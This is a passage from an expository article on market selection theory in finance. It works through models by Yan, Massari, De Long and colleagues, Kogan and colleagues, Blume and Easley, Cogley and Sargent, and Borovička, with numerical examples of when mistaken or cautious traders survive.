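The argument for dropping risk aversion relied on a bounded supply of goods, which rules out lasting growth. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. There, too, one index decides who survives, but it contains relative risk aversion as well as patience and belief accuracy. Blume and Easley derive such an index in a simple example. After dropping a term that all traders share, it reads:

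survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error − relative risk aversion × growth rate,

where the growth rate is the average yearly change in the logarithm of total supply, and the highest index survives. (Yan uses the opposite sign, so in his paper the lowest index survives.)

The new term comes from saving. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, when extra consumption will be worth less to them. The higher a trader's relative risk aversion, the faster that value falls as he gets richer, and the less reason he has to save for a richer future.

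Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3%. Two investors are equally patient and both know these numbers, but one has a relative risk aversion of 1 (log utility) and the other has a relative risk aversion of 3. Their indices differ by 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year. Once the log investor owns nearly everything, the more risk-averse investor's consumption grows at a third of the economy's rate, or about 0.7% a year. His consumption doubles roughly every century, but his share of total consumption halves every 52 years. He vanishes by the relative test even though he grows steadily richer and his beliefs are accurate.

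The same gap can also let a bolder investor survive despite being wrong. When people disagree about average growth, the yearly belief error is half the square of the ratio of the mistake to the standard deviation. An advantage of 0.04 therefore outweighs a mistake of up to 0.85 percentage points. A log investor who believes that the economy grows by 1.2% a year, or by 2.8%, would still drive out the accurate investor with a risk aversion of 3. Yan found that preferences need to differ only slightly for an irrational investor to be able to dominate the market. This is consistent with the formula, in which the advantage of a risk aversion of 1 over 1.1 outweighs a mistake of about 0.2 percentage points.

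Standard preferences use one number for both a person's dislike of risk and his reluctance to shift consumption between dates. Only the reluctance matters for survival in this case, so growth does not put traders at a disadvantage for investing timidly. Blume and Easley point out that their calculation would be the same in an economy without uncertainty, and they therefore consider the label "risk aversion" misleading here. In an economy that shrinks fast enough, the trader with the higher number has the advantage. Some economists use preferences that separate the two attitudes. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, cites work by Borovička and by Dindo in which traders with such preferences can survive together despite having different beliefs.

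If investors share the same preferences and differ only in beliefs, growth matters less. Kogan, Ross and colleagues prove that the market selection hypothesis holds for such investors if either total supply or relative risk aversion is bounded, and that the result doesn't extend much further. To see why one of the two must be bounded, suppose investors dislike a gamble over a given sum equally however rich they are, so that their relative risk aversion rises with wealth. The accurate investor's consumption then pulls ahead of the mistaken one's by a fixed amount each year. In an economy that grows exponentially, the gap becomes trivial relative to the total, and each investor ends up consuming close to half.

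Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, extends Yan's model to people who measure their consumption against a standard that rises with the economy. If their relative risk aversion is above 1, those who care most about the standard survive, other things equal, because they save for the higher consumption they will need to keep up with it. If it is below 1, those who care least survive.

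Muraviev's investors also have to estimate the current growth rate from a public signal, and some misjudge how informative the signal is. If all of them overrate it or all underrate it, the one who judges it most accurately survives. When some overrate it and others underrate it, an investor who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as pure noise can survive while one who trusts it far too much disappears. Too much confidence can therefore do more harm than too little, just as betting above the Kelly amount can do more harm than betting below it.

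### How many years selection takes

Yan also asked how fast mistaken investors would disappear if everyone had the same preferences. After calibrating the model, he called the process "excessively slow." Fedyk and Walden say in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* that earlier research suggested it may take hundreds of years.

A calculation with round numbers gives the same order of magnitude. Suppose a stock index returns 6% a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, and an investor expects 7.2%, a fifth too much. His belief error is half the square of 0.012/0.2, or 0.0018 a year. If he and his accurate rival are log investors, his wealth relative to the rival's halves in about 385 years. If both have a relative risk aversion of 3, his relative consumption takes three times as long to halve. He would also find it very hard to discover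 his mistake, because estimating the average to within a standard error of 1.2 percentage points would take about 280 years of returns. The error is small relative to the volatility of returns, which makes selection slow and also makes it doubtful that anyone in the market has the accurate belief.

Selection is faster when investors can be wrong about more assets. Errors about unrelated stocks add up, so an investor who makes the same mistake on 50 of them has a belief error of 0.09 a year, and his relative wealth halves in less than eight years. That error outweighs the gaps in patience and risk aversion in the examples above. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) calibrates a model with many assets. After about 25 years, an investor in that model whose return estimates are off by 20% has lost nearly 95% of both his wealth and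 his consumption.

Selection takes decades to centuries, depending on how many separate risks people trade. The fast result compares the mistaken investor with rational ones who know the expected return of every asset. Real investors have to estimate those returns, and the 280 years of data needed for one stock index are no easier to find for 50 separate stocks. If nearly everyone is wrong by similar amounts in different directions, wealth changes hands quickly but doesn't go to anyone who knows the true expected returns.

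### Very many traders

The index also fails to settle who survives when there are so many traders that none owns a noticeable share. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, compares two groups in such an economy, where the supply of goods is bounded and all traders are equally patient. The skilled traders start with no opinion about the chance of an event and learn from outcomes by Bayes' rule. Each unskilled trader holds one fixed belief about that chance, and together their beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1.

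Each unskilled trader's beliefs are fixed, but wealth moves among these traders as Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses, so as a group they bet about as well as the skilled traders. Saving therefore determines which group survives, as it determined the fate of the trader who copied market prices in Massari's later work. If relative risk aversion is below 1, the unskilled traders save more to exploit what they see as bargains, and the skilled group vanishes. If it is above 1, they save less, and the unskilled group vanishes. If it equals 1 (log utility), both groups survive.

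This happens far more slowly than elimination by belief error. Massari's approximations imply that, with a risk aversion of 3, the skilled group's wealth relative to the unskilled group's grows with the cube root of time, rising about tenfold between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. With a risk aversion of 1/2, it falls by a factor of about 32 over the same period.

Whether the skilled traders' disappearance counts as a failure of the market selection hypothesis depends on what "correct beliefs" means. Suppose that chance sets the probability of the event once, before trading starts, and that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The skilled traders then know as much as anyone could at that point, so their beliefs are correct. With a risk aversion below 1, they vanish anyway. The survivors are unskilled traders whose fixed beliefs happened to be close to the probability that chance set,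 and no one could have identified them in advance. The price in Massari's market still approaches the event's true probability, whereas Ann and Ben's market eliminated the worse forecaster and got the price wrong.

In an economy with a limited number of traders, the one closest to the truth pulls ahead too fast for this to happen. Disagreement and the apparent bargains disappear, and differences in saving change how much each survivor ends up with but not who survives. Real markets have many traders with similar strategies and a limited number of trading periods, and Massari argues that the very large economy approximates such markets well.

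### When beliefs change the odds

In every model so far, the true probabilities don't depend on what traders believe. In some markets, traders' confidence affects what happens, so it's unclear which belief selection should favor. Norman gives a small example with log investors. One consumer believes that state 0 has a chance of 0.6 each period, and the other believes the same of state 1. The true chance of state 0 is 0.6 whenever the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs puts it at 0.5 or more, and 0.4 otherwise. The richer consumer is therefore always right, because his greater wealth determines which chance is the true one.

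Both start with equal wealth, and the first period brings state 0. The first consumer's share rises to 60%, which shifts the odds toward his forecast. In Norman's simulated run, he drives out the other consumer after a spell of volatility. With that 60% share, the rules give him about a 73% chance of ending up with all the wealth. If the first period had brought state 1, the odds would have favored the other consumer. Early luck can therefore decide the outcome, but outcomes don't always depend on luck when beliefs are self-fulfilling. Norman also studies an economy in which expectations can trap interest rates at zero, and shows that under a plausible form of inflation targeting, selection leads to the central bank's target and away from the trap.

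Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer (2023) built a larger model of this kind, which Toda (2026) describes and re-examines in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*. The chance of an event in any week equals the population's average belief, with everyone counting equally. Prices reflect an average in which the rich count for more. People therefore gain wealth in the long run if their beliefs are closer to the equally weighted average than the price is. Each week they move their beliefs about 2% of the way toward the latest outcome. They live for 50 years on average, and newcomers with random beliefs and average wealth replace those who die. This turnover maintains disagreement and prevents any single belief from dominating permanently.

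Bouchaud and Farmer reported that their model produces a realistic distribution of wealth, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7 (0 means everyone is equally rich and 1 means one person owns everything) and a median wealth of 39% of the average. Toda found that their program had first averaged the wealth of each line of successive people over 250 dates. This smooths out gains and losses and so understates how unequal people are on any one date. On the final date of the same simulation, the Gini coefficient is 0.883 and the median is about 0.5% of the average.

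Toda's correction strengthens the claim that disagreement alone can make people very unequal, even when no one has better information than anyone else. But it also removes the close match with real data, which was the main reason to think that actual fortunes arise this way. Bouchaud (2026) makes a similarly limited claim for the models he reviews in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, calling them "plausible generative scenarios, not established truths."

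## Optimists who outgrow accurate but cautious investors

An accurate investor who is more cautious than a log investor holds less stock than the amount that would make his wealth grow fastest. A rival who overrates stocks, or underrates their risk, holds more, and his mistake may bring him closer to that amount. In the economies of the previous section, the accurate investor could make up for his caution by saving more, but in some markets he can't.

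J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in two papers that investors with mistaken beliefs can do well. Their 1990 model lets these investors move prices but does not follow their wealth over the long run. Their 1991 model follows their wealth but assumes that prices don't react to their trades. Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield later solved a model that includes both price effects and long-run wealth, and it supports only part of the earlier conclusion.

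### Noise traders who scare off their opponents

A noise trader acts on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. Friedman and Fama expected better-informed investors to trade against noise traders and take their money. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, asked what happens if trading against them is risky.

In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend forever, say 5 cents a period per unit. Anyone can turn $1 into a unit of the safe asset and back again at any time, so its price never changes. The other asset is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Because the dividends are identical, it ought to cost $1 too. But noise traders misjudge what it will sell for next period, and the size of their mistake varies at random from one period to the next. The other investors are sophisticated, meaning that they know exactly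 how prices behave. Everybody buys when young and has to sell one period later. The average price of the second asset is then

1 + μρ/r − Aμ²s²/(r(1 + r)²),

where μ is the noise traders' fraction of all investors, ρ is their average mistake (positive if they are bullish), s is the standard deviation of their mistakes, r is the dividend, and A measures how much investors dislike a gamble over a given sum.

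Suppose half of the investors are noise traders, their mistakes average zero with a standard deviation of 20 cents, and A is 2. The asset then costs about 64 cents on average. At that price it pays a dividend of 7.8% a period, compared with 5% on the safe asset, although the only risk in this economy comes from the noise traders' changing opinions. A sophisticated investor knows that the asset is underpriced but buys only a limited amount, because the noise traders may be gloomier by the time he has to sell. If investors could wait many periods before selling, the price would move closer to $1.

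Noise traders can earn some of this extra return themselves. Their average return minus that of the sophisticated investors is

ρ − (1 + r)²(ρ² + s²)/(Aμs²).

The first ρ is there because bullish traders hold more of the asset and so earn more of its extra return. The ρ² term reduces this gain because their own demand raises the price they pay. The s² in the numerator is the loss from bad timing. A noise trader buys most when other noise traders are buying, so he tends to buy high and sell low, as Friedman argued. The denominator grows with the risk that noise traders create, which limits these losses by discouraging sophisticated investors from betting against them.

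Noise traders who are bearish on average always earn less than sophisticated investors, and so do extremely bullish ones. Moderately bullish ones can earn more, but only if Aμs is greater than 2(1 + r)². In the example, Aμs is 0.2 and would have to exceed 2.2, so noise traders could not earn more at any level of bullishness. If the standard deviation of the mistakes were 5 cents, the condition could hold at a positive average price, but only with investors more than 40 times as averse to risk. The result is therefore possible but hard to obtain at ordinary levels of risk aversion when dividends are certain. Uncertain dividends make it easier because they give sophisticated investors another reason to limit their positions, but noise traders then earn part of their extra return by bearing real risk.

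De Long and colleagues left open whether this would let noise traders survive. Noise traders' returns vary more, so they might have a small chance of great wealth and otherwise be "poor virtually for certain". De Long and colleagues had found no tractable way to test for long-run wealth in a model where noise traders affect prices.

In a model of imitation, a few new investors in each generation switch to whichever strategy earned more in the last one. If dividends are riskless, the outcome depends on how many noise traders there are at the start. Above a threshold, they create so much risk that sophisticated investors limit their bets against them, and the noise traders earn more and take over. Below it, they dwindle. If dividends are uncertain, noise traders never die out, provided that they are bullish on average and imitation is slow enough. When there are few of them, they barely affect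 the price, so they lose little through bad timing and still earn extra for holding more of a risky asset. If newcomers instead compare the utility each strategy gave its users, which accounts for risk, noise traders dwindle, because sophisticated investors always have the higher expected utility.

### Wealth at fixed prices

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied the long-run wealth of traders who misjudge the variance of returns and whose trades do not move prices. They found that such traders can end up with a high share of total wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risk and consume more than rational investors.

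An example with fixed prices shows how this can happen. Suppose stocks return 6% a year more than a safe asset on average, with a volatility of 18%. An investor with constant relative risk aversion puts this fraction of his wealth in stocks:

expected excess return ÷ (relative risk aversion × variance).

An accurate investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 puts 0.06/(3 × 0.0324), or 62%, of his wealth in stocks. An equally risk-averse investor who wrongly expects stocks to beat the safe rate by 9% puts in 93%. If an investor holds a fraction w in stocks, his wealth grows faster than the safe rate by w × 0.06 − w² × 0.0324/2. Growth is fastest when w is 0.06/0.0324, or 185%, which requires borrowing and is the amount an accurate log investor would choose.

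| Investor | Share in stocks | Average return above the safe rate | Growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, risk aversion 3 | 62% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Expects 9%, risk aversion 3 | 93% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Accurate, log investor | 185% | 11.1% | 5.6% |

The optimist's wealth grows about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than that of the accurate investor with the same risk aversion, so his relative wealth doubles in about 64 years. Even then, there is about a 6% chance that bad luck has left him behind. That chance falls to 2% after about 112 years.

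At fixed prices, the optimist outgrows the accurate investor as long as his share in stocks is less than 309%, which is as far above 185% as 62% is below it. He would have to expect an excess return of 30%, five times the true figure, to lose this advantage. His portfolio is still too risky for his own preferences. If he knew the true odds, he would give up almost half a percentage point of return a year to hold the accurate investor's portfolio instead.

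The example so far leaves out spending. Suppose both investors also choose how much to spend each year and are equally patient. The optimist expects to be richer, so with a relative risk aversion of 3 he spends about an extra 1.5% of his wealth each year. This outweighs his extra growth of 1.1 percentage points, and his wealth relative to the accurate investor's halves about every 150 years.

The result is different if the investor's mistake is about risk. An investor who correctly expects 6% but thinks the volatility is 14.7% instead of 18% also puts 93% in stocks, but he spends only about 0.6% more of his wealth each year. His wealth therefore still grows almost half a percentage point a year faster than the accurate investor's, and doubles relative to it about every 150 years. De Long and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in 1991 and found that such traders can prevail despite consuming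 more. The accurate investor has no contract that would let him profit from the other's mistake, because they can trade only a stock and a safe asset, and neither pays out according to volatility alone.

### When prices respond

One objection to assuming fixed prices is that once the optimists owned most of the wealth, their demand would raise stock prices and lower returns, which might remove the advantage of holding more stocks. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) tested this argument in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, using a model where the traders' demand sets the price.

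The model has one stock, which pays a single dividend on a known final date, and a bond that pays one unit on the same date. News about the dividend arrives continuously. Two traders each start with half of the stock, have the same relative risk aversion γ, and consume only on the final date. One knows the dividend's true growth rate, and the other misjudges it by a constant amount. His optimism η is this error divided by the variance σ² of dividend growth. With a volatility of 18%, overestimating growth by 3 points a year gives an η of 0.03/0.0324, or 0.93. A pessimist has a negative η.

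On the final date, the traders divide the dividend according to the formula

mistaken trader's consumption ÷ accurate trader's consumption = (b × ξ)^(1/γ).

Here ξ is the probability that the mistaken trader gave to the actual history, divided by its true probability. Its logarithm falls by η²σ²/2 a year on average, which is his belief error. The number b depends on how much weight in the final division each trader can buy with his half of the stock. If the economy lasts T years, the logarithm of b is (γ − 1)ησ²T. Taking logarithms of the formula and adding the two parts shows that each extra year changes the log of the consumption ratio on average by

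(σ²/γ) × η × (γ − 1 − η/2).

This is positive when η lies between 0 and 2(γ − 1) and negative outside that range. Luck adds a random term to the total, but that term grows only with the square root of T, so the sign determines the outcome if the economy lasts long enough. Moderate optimists end up with nearly everything, while pessimists and extreme optimists vanish. With log utility, γ is 1 and the range is empty, so every mistaken trader vanishes.

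The optimist outgrows the accurate trader because the accurate trader gives up too much to protect against bad news about the dividend. Investors with risk aversion γ above 1 will pay a lot for claims that pay off after such news. The optimist thinks bad news is unlikely and prefers claims on good histories, so his trading makes protection cheaper. The accurate trader then buys more of it, giving up consumption in good histories, including quite likely ones. The protection pays off only occasionally, so the optimist usually ends up with more. By the same formula, if γ were below 1, accurate traders would take too much risk and mild pessimists would outgrow them.

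With a γ of 3 and a volatility of 18%, an optimist outgrows an accurate trader when η is between 0 and 4, which corresponds to overestimating growth by up to 13 percentage points a year. A trader who overestimates growth by 3 points typically consumes twice as much as the accurate trader in an economy that lasts 45 years, and four times as much in one that lasts 90.

The objection is right that the stock price responds to the optimist's wealth, but the response is too small to stop him from outgrowing the accurate trader. When the accurate trader owns nearly everything, the stock returns 9.7 percentage points a year more than the bond. An optimist with little wealth who expected that gap to stay constant would then grow his wealth 1.8 points a year faster than the accurate trader. When the optimist owns nearly everything, the gap is 6.7 points, and his wealth still grows 1.2 points a year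 faster.

The range is much narrower when the dividend is less volatile. An optimist can overestimate growth by up to 2(γ − 1)σ² and still win, where γ is risk aversion and σ is the dividend's volatility. With a risk aversion of 3 and a volatility of 3%, that is only about a third of a percentage point. So optimists have a wide margin in this model only if the dividend they misjudge is as volatile as the stock market.

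Assuming fixed prices also gives the wrong answer for extreme optimists. If a small optimist treated the accurate trader's prices as permanent, he would outgrow the accurate trader for any η up to 2γ(γ − 1), or 12 in this example, where the true limit is 4. Kogan and colleagues trace the difference to the optimist's portfolio. He believes stocks are underpriced while accurate traders set the price, but he expects dividends to rise so much that optimists will own the market and the low price will disappear. Stocks pay most in that case, so he buys extra stock as insurance against losing the low price. He therefore holds 1 + η times his wealth in stock for the first part of the economy's life, instead of 1 + η/γ times.

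The limit of 2(γ − 1) follows from this portfolio. At the accurate trader's prices, the growth-maximizing share in stocks is γ, and the accurate trader holds 1. A trader who holds 2γ − 1 is equally far above the maximum and grows at the same rate as the accurate trader. The optimist therefore grows faster only if his share, 1 + η, is less than 2γ − 1, or η < 2(γ − 1). With γ = 3 and η = 5, he holds six times his wealth in stock, which is above the limit of five, so he grows more slowly than the accurate trader.

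As in the growing economy of the previous section, the accurate trader can get richer even as his share of wealth shrinks toward zero. If the dividend grows by 5% a year on average and he trades with the optimist who is wrong by 3 points, his final consumption grows by about 1.8% for each year that the economy lasts.

The accurate trader isn't badly off by his own standards. Kogan and colleagues' 2003 working paper uses the true probabilities to calculate the certain amount of consumption that each trader would value as much as his position. Over long horizons, the accurate trader's amount grows as fast as if he consumed the whole dividend, even when his share goes to zero, because he has plenty to consume in slumps, when he values consumption most. The optimist's amount grows about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly. If his trades had not moved prices against him, he would have lost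 only about 0.5 points.

### Moving prices with almost no money

The 1991 argument, like Friedman's, also assumed that traders with little wealth have little effect on prices. Kogan and his co-authors show that this can be false. In a 2004 draft, they give a one-period example. Output will be between 0 and 1, and low outputs are less likely than high ones, with a one in 10,000 chance of output below 0.01. If one log investor owns everything, a claim to all output (the stock) costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain.

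Suppose another trader wants 99% of output whenever it falls below 0.01, and a constant 0.0099 units otherwise. His plan costs about 3% of all wealth, but it halves the stock price from 0.50 to 0.25. If the threshold is instead 0.001 and he takes 99.9% of output below it, he needs only 0.3% of all wealth, and the stock price is still about 0.25.

In the worst outcomes, he leaves the log investor with 1% of an already tiny output, which makes the log investor's marginal utility there 100 times as high. Claims on those outcomes become so expensive that they make up 48% of the bond's value, up from 1%. The stock pays almost nothing in those outcomes, so its price relative to the bond falls by half. With log investors, a dollar spent on claims to an outcome moves the price of those claims in inverse proportion to total consumption in that outcome, so a small trader can have a large effect by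 betting on disasters.

The example assumed that trader's demand, but ordinary pessimism produces a similar one. Suppose two log investors start with equal wealth in an economy that lasts 50 years. The dividend grows by 5% a year with a volatility of 15%, but one investor believes that it shrinks by 4% a year. After 25 years of average news, his share of wealth has fallen from 50% to about 1%. Kogan and colleagues show that claims on very bad outcomes are still far more expensive than they would be without him, and by their formula the stock is about 8.5% cheaper. The effect doesn't depend on extreme positions. Early on, he keeps about a fifth of his wealth in stock and the rest in bonds. By year 25 he is selling stock short, but Kogan and colleagues prove that his position never exceeds a fixed multiple of his wealth.

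The effect can be much larger over longer horizons. In an economy that lasts 400 years, a pessimist who underestimates growth by 4.5 points a year typically owns about 0.1% of all wealth by year 150, but the stock's excess return per unit of volatility is still about 0.45, three times what it would be without him. His influence fades only around the middle of the economy's life. These figures depend on the stock paying nothing for 400 years, because disagreement about yearly growth compounds over the whole period and makes remote disasters matter a great deal to today's price. Such beliefs would matter less if the stock paid dividends every year.

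### Which results survive when people consume along the way

Nobody in the 2006 model consumes before the final date, so the accurate trader can't offset his caution by saving more. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2017) removes this restriction. It compares two traders in a complete market who share the same preferences and patience and differ only in their beliefs.

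Their survival condition compares two quantities. The first is accumulated disagreement, the size of log ξ from the formula above, which keeps growing if one trader stays wrong. The second is the amount of disagreement that is consistent with a given split of consumption. If the mistaken trader consumes a share w of the total, this amount is the area under the curve of absolute risk aversion (relative risk aversion divided by consumption) between the two traders' consumption levels. The two quantities must be equal at every date, apart from a constant that depends on initial wealth.

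With constant relative risk aversion γ, the area is γ × log((1 − w)/w), however large the economy is, so the optimist's share w must fall toward zero as disagreement accumulates. An optimist with a γ of 3 who overestimates growth by 3 percentage points at a volatility of 18% has a belief error of 0.0139 a year, so his share takes about 1,000 years to fall from one half to 1%. In the 2006 model, an optimist with the same beliefs and risk aversion outgrows the accurate investor.

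If relative risk aversion rises with consumption, economic growth widens the gap between the two traders' log marginal utilities for any given split of consumption. The mistaken trader survives if this gap widens faster than disagreement accumulates. When the economy and the disagreement both grow steadily, he survives if relative risk aversion rises faster than the logarithm of consumption, and vanishes if it rises more slowly. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a relative risk aversion of (1 + consumption)^α, with which he survives for any α above 0 and up to 1. With an α of 0.1, he survives even though risk aversion only rises from 1.07 to 2.0 while consumption grows a thousandfold. The elimination of mistaken traders under constant relative risk aversion is therefore a borderline case, although in this example the difference would take centuries of growth to show.

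Whether a mistaken trader influences prices is separate from whether he survives, and depends on how much his share fluctuates and how strongly the accurate trader reacts. If the accurate trader has a relative risk aversion of 1,000, a fall of 0.1% in his consumption multiplies his marginal utility by about 2.7, so a rival with a tiny but unsteady share can keep moving prices. In some economies a mistaken trader vanishes and still has a permanent effect on prices, and a trader can also survive without having one.

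If relative risk aversion or total supply is bounded, mistaken traders vanish and lose their influence on prices in the long run. This result uses a stricter test of influence than the 2006 paper. The test is based on the prices of claims to individual outcomes, and some long-lived assets could remain mispriced even if mistaken traders have no influence by this measure. The limit on risk aversion holds for every utility function in the family that finance models most often use, except constant absolute risk aversion, which De Long and his co-authors assumed in 1990.

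## Cautious traders when insurance is missing or the odds are unknown

In a complete market, where traders can bet on every disagreement, accurate traders usually outlast equally patient but mistaken ones. Real markets lack most of the contracts they would need to be complete. Nobody sells insurance against a bad decade for wages, and a tenant who thinks houses are overpriced has hardly any way to bet on it.

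Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that accurate traders can vanish from the market when insurance is missing. If mistaken optimists push up the price of an asset, an accurate trader earns a low return on his savings, so he consumes more now and less later. This is his best choice at that price, but it shrinks his wealth.

### An orchard with one kind of share

Suppose everyone lives off an orchard. Each share pays 1.5 baskets of fruit in a good year and half a basket in a bad one, and the fruit doesn't keep. Good and bad years are equally likely. Shares are the only asset people can trade. One trader knows the odds, and the other believes that 70% of years are good. Both have a discount factor of 0.95 and a relative risk aversion of 1/2, so a better return makes them save more.

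If the optimist owns nearly all the shares, they cost about 11% more than they would if everyone knew the odds, and the accurate trader finds them too expensive to keep. For each share he owns, he eats 1.80 baskets in a good year and 0.60 in a bad one, a fifth more than the share pays. He sells shares to cover the difference, so his holding shrinks by about 1% a year and halves every 72 years. If the accurate trader instead starts out owning nearly all the shares, they are cheaper, but he still loses ground because the optimist thinks they are a bargain, eats less than his own shares pay and buys more.

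The accurate trader knows exactly what the optimist gets wrong but can't profit from it, because selling a share gives up the fruit of bad years as well as good ones, and his only other choice is to consume his wealth. If traders could also buy a ticket that pays only after a good harvest, the accurate trader would sell such tickets to the optimist. The optimist's consumption would then halve relative to the accurate trader's about every four years.

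The result also depends on how saving responds to expected returns. Log investors spend the same fraction of their wealth whatever returns they expect. In the orchard, two log investors would each eat exactly what their shares pay, and their holdings would never change. With a relative risk aversion above 1, the optimist would spend more now in expectation of good harvests, and the accurate trader would end up owning the orchard. Blume and Easley also report Sandroni's observation that accurate traders with log utility have the advantage even in incomplete markets.

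Missing contracts don't always help mistaken traders. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, cites work by Coury and Sciubba, among others, and notes that the missing contracts have to be ones that stop these traders from betting on their mistaken beliefs. If Ann and Ben could trade only a safe bond and their incomes didn't depend on the weather, neither would ever lose money because they disagreed about rain. In the orchard, by contrast, the optimist could act on his mistake through his saving, using the one available asset, and the accurate trader had no contract that would let him bet against the optimist.

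### Fear that leads to saving

In the orchard, a trader gains by being too hopeful. A trader who is too fearful can also gain from a missing contract. *Market Prices of Risk with Diverse Beliefs, Learning, and Catastrophes*, by Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, shows this by comparing two versions of the same economy.

Total income in this economy grows by 3% in a normal year, falls by 1% in a mild recession and falls by 10% in a deep one. About one year in seven is a recession, and one recession in ten is deep. Two kinds of people each receive half of all income. They are equally patient and have the same relative risk aversion of 2. One kind knows the odds. The other starts out as if he had seen five deep recessions and five mild ones, so he expects half of all recessions to be deep. After a normal year, he puts the chance of a deep recession in the next year at about 4%, when it is really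 0.8%.

The trader learns by Bayes' rule, but slowly, because recessions are rare. After 80 years he will typically have seen about eleven recessions, one of them deep, and will still expect nearly 30% of recessions to be deep.

If the market is complete, the fearful trader buys claims that pay off in a deep contraction and pays for them by selling claims that pay off in a mild one. The informed trader takes the other side of both trades and grows rich on average, because deep contractions happen less often than the fearful trader expects. But his consumption swings more, because in a deep contraction he loses income and also has to pay out on the insurance.

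If people can trade only a safe bond, wealth moves from the informed trader to the fearful one instead. The fearful trader can't buy insurance, so he protects himself by saving. The interest rate adjusts until the informed trader is willing to borrow from him. The informed trader keeps borrowing until he owes twice his annual income, the most the model allows. Cogley and his co-authors averaged 50,000 simulated histories of 200 years each and found that he reaches this limit around year 80. In a companion paper, *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2013), Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov report that both kinds of trader survive in the long run, with the fearful one holding the financial wealth.

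The informed trader can keep consuming, because he keeps his income and the debt limit stops him from pledging too much of it. Each type of trader's share of consumption stays close to its share of income. The fearful trader ends up with the savings because he overestimates a risk that he can't insure against. In a complete market, the same mistake would have cost him money.

Datta and Sethi (2023), in *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth*, model an economy whose only assets are cash and bonds that may default. In their model, wealth shifts toward optimists when borrowers repay in full and toward pessimists when many default. After good years, both borrowing and the face value of the debt grow.

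### When attitudes to risk and to time come apart

In the orchard and in the bond economy, saving decided who got rich. Standard preferences restrict how people save, because they tie the willingness to shift consumption between dates to the dislike of risk. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures that willingness as the number of percentage points by which a person's planned consumption growth rises when the return on saving rises by one point. Under standard preferences it equals 1 divided by relative risk aversion, so a person with a risk aversion of 5 has an elasticity of 0.2. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, let the two numbers vary independently.

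Borovička (2020) works out who survives when people have such preferences. The market is complete, so no insurance is missing. The total supply of goods grows at an uncertain rate. Two groups have identical preferences, but one misjudges average growth and never learns. QuantEcon's lecture on this paper, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, gives the formulas.

Suppose that accurate traders own nearly everything and that one optimist has very little. Let ω be his mistake about the growth rate divided by the volatility σ of growth, γ the relative risk aversion that everyone shares, and ψ the elasticity. He puts a fraction 1 + ω/(γσ) of his wealth in stock. Each year his wealth outgrows that of the accurate traders, on average, by

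ωσ − (ω/γ)(σ + ω/(2γ)) + (ψ − 1)(ωσ + ω²/(2γ)).

The first term is the extra return he earns by holding more stock, which pays a risk premium. The second term is the growth he loses to the larger swings in his portfolio. The last term comes from saving. He expects his portfolio to do better than other people's, and if ψ is above 1, he responds by saving more.

A similar formula covers an accurate trader with very little wealth in an economy of optimists. The table shows both cases, in rounded percentage points of growth a year. It assumes a volatility of 2%, a risk aversion of 5, an elasticity of 1.5 and an optimist who overestimates growth by half a percentage point.

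| Trader with very little wealth | Wealth in stock | Stock premium | Volatility | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist among accurate traders | 350% | +0.50 | −0.23 | +0.56 | +0.84 |
| Accurate trader among optimists | −150% | +0.75 | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.79 |

Prices explain the second row. When optimists own nearly everything, they bid stock up until it returns 0.3 percentage points a year less than the safe asset, and the accurate trader gains by selling it short. Each trader's wealth therefore grows faster than the market's when he is poor, and neither can vanish. Borovička writes that the poor trader can "outsave" his extinction. Under standard preferences, the elasticity would be 0.2, the optimist's saving entry would be −0.90, and his wealth would grow about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's until he vanished.

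The two totals always add up to (ω²/γ) × (ψ − 1/γ), because everything that favors one trader over the other cancels. Both traders can survive only if both totals are positive, which requires the elasticity to be greater than 1 divided by risk aversion. If the elasticity equals 1 divided by risk aversion, as under standard preferences, the totals sum to zero and the more accurate trader wins. If it is smaller, both totals can be negative, and then whichever trader falls behind keeps falling.

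QuantEcon calculates the outcome at each level of risk aversion if the elasticity stays at about 1.5 and the optimist again overestimates growth by half a point.

| Relative risk aversion | Who survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.39 | whichever trader gets far enough ahead |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | the accurate trader |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | both |
| above 10.7 | the optimist |

Traders with very little risk aversion bet very large sums on their disagreements. A trader who has lost most of his wealth then holds such a volatile portfolio that he will probably lose the rest, whether or not his beliefs are accurate.

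At the other extreme, people hardly bet on their disagreement, but stock pays a large premium and the optimist still holds more of it. With a risk aversion of 12, an accurate trader who has become poor holds almost no stock, because the optimists have bid away its premium. He expects low returns on his savings, so he spends a larger share of his wealth than they do. His share of total wealth shrinks by about 0.08% a year, so slowly that it would take almost 900 years to halve. He is no more averse to risk than anyone else in this economy. He loses because the whole population is very cautious, which leaves large rewards for anyone who underrates the danger.

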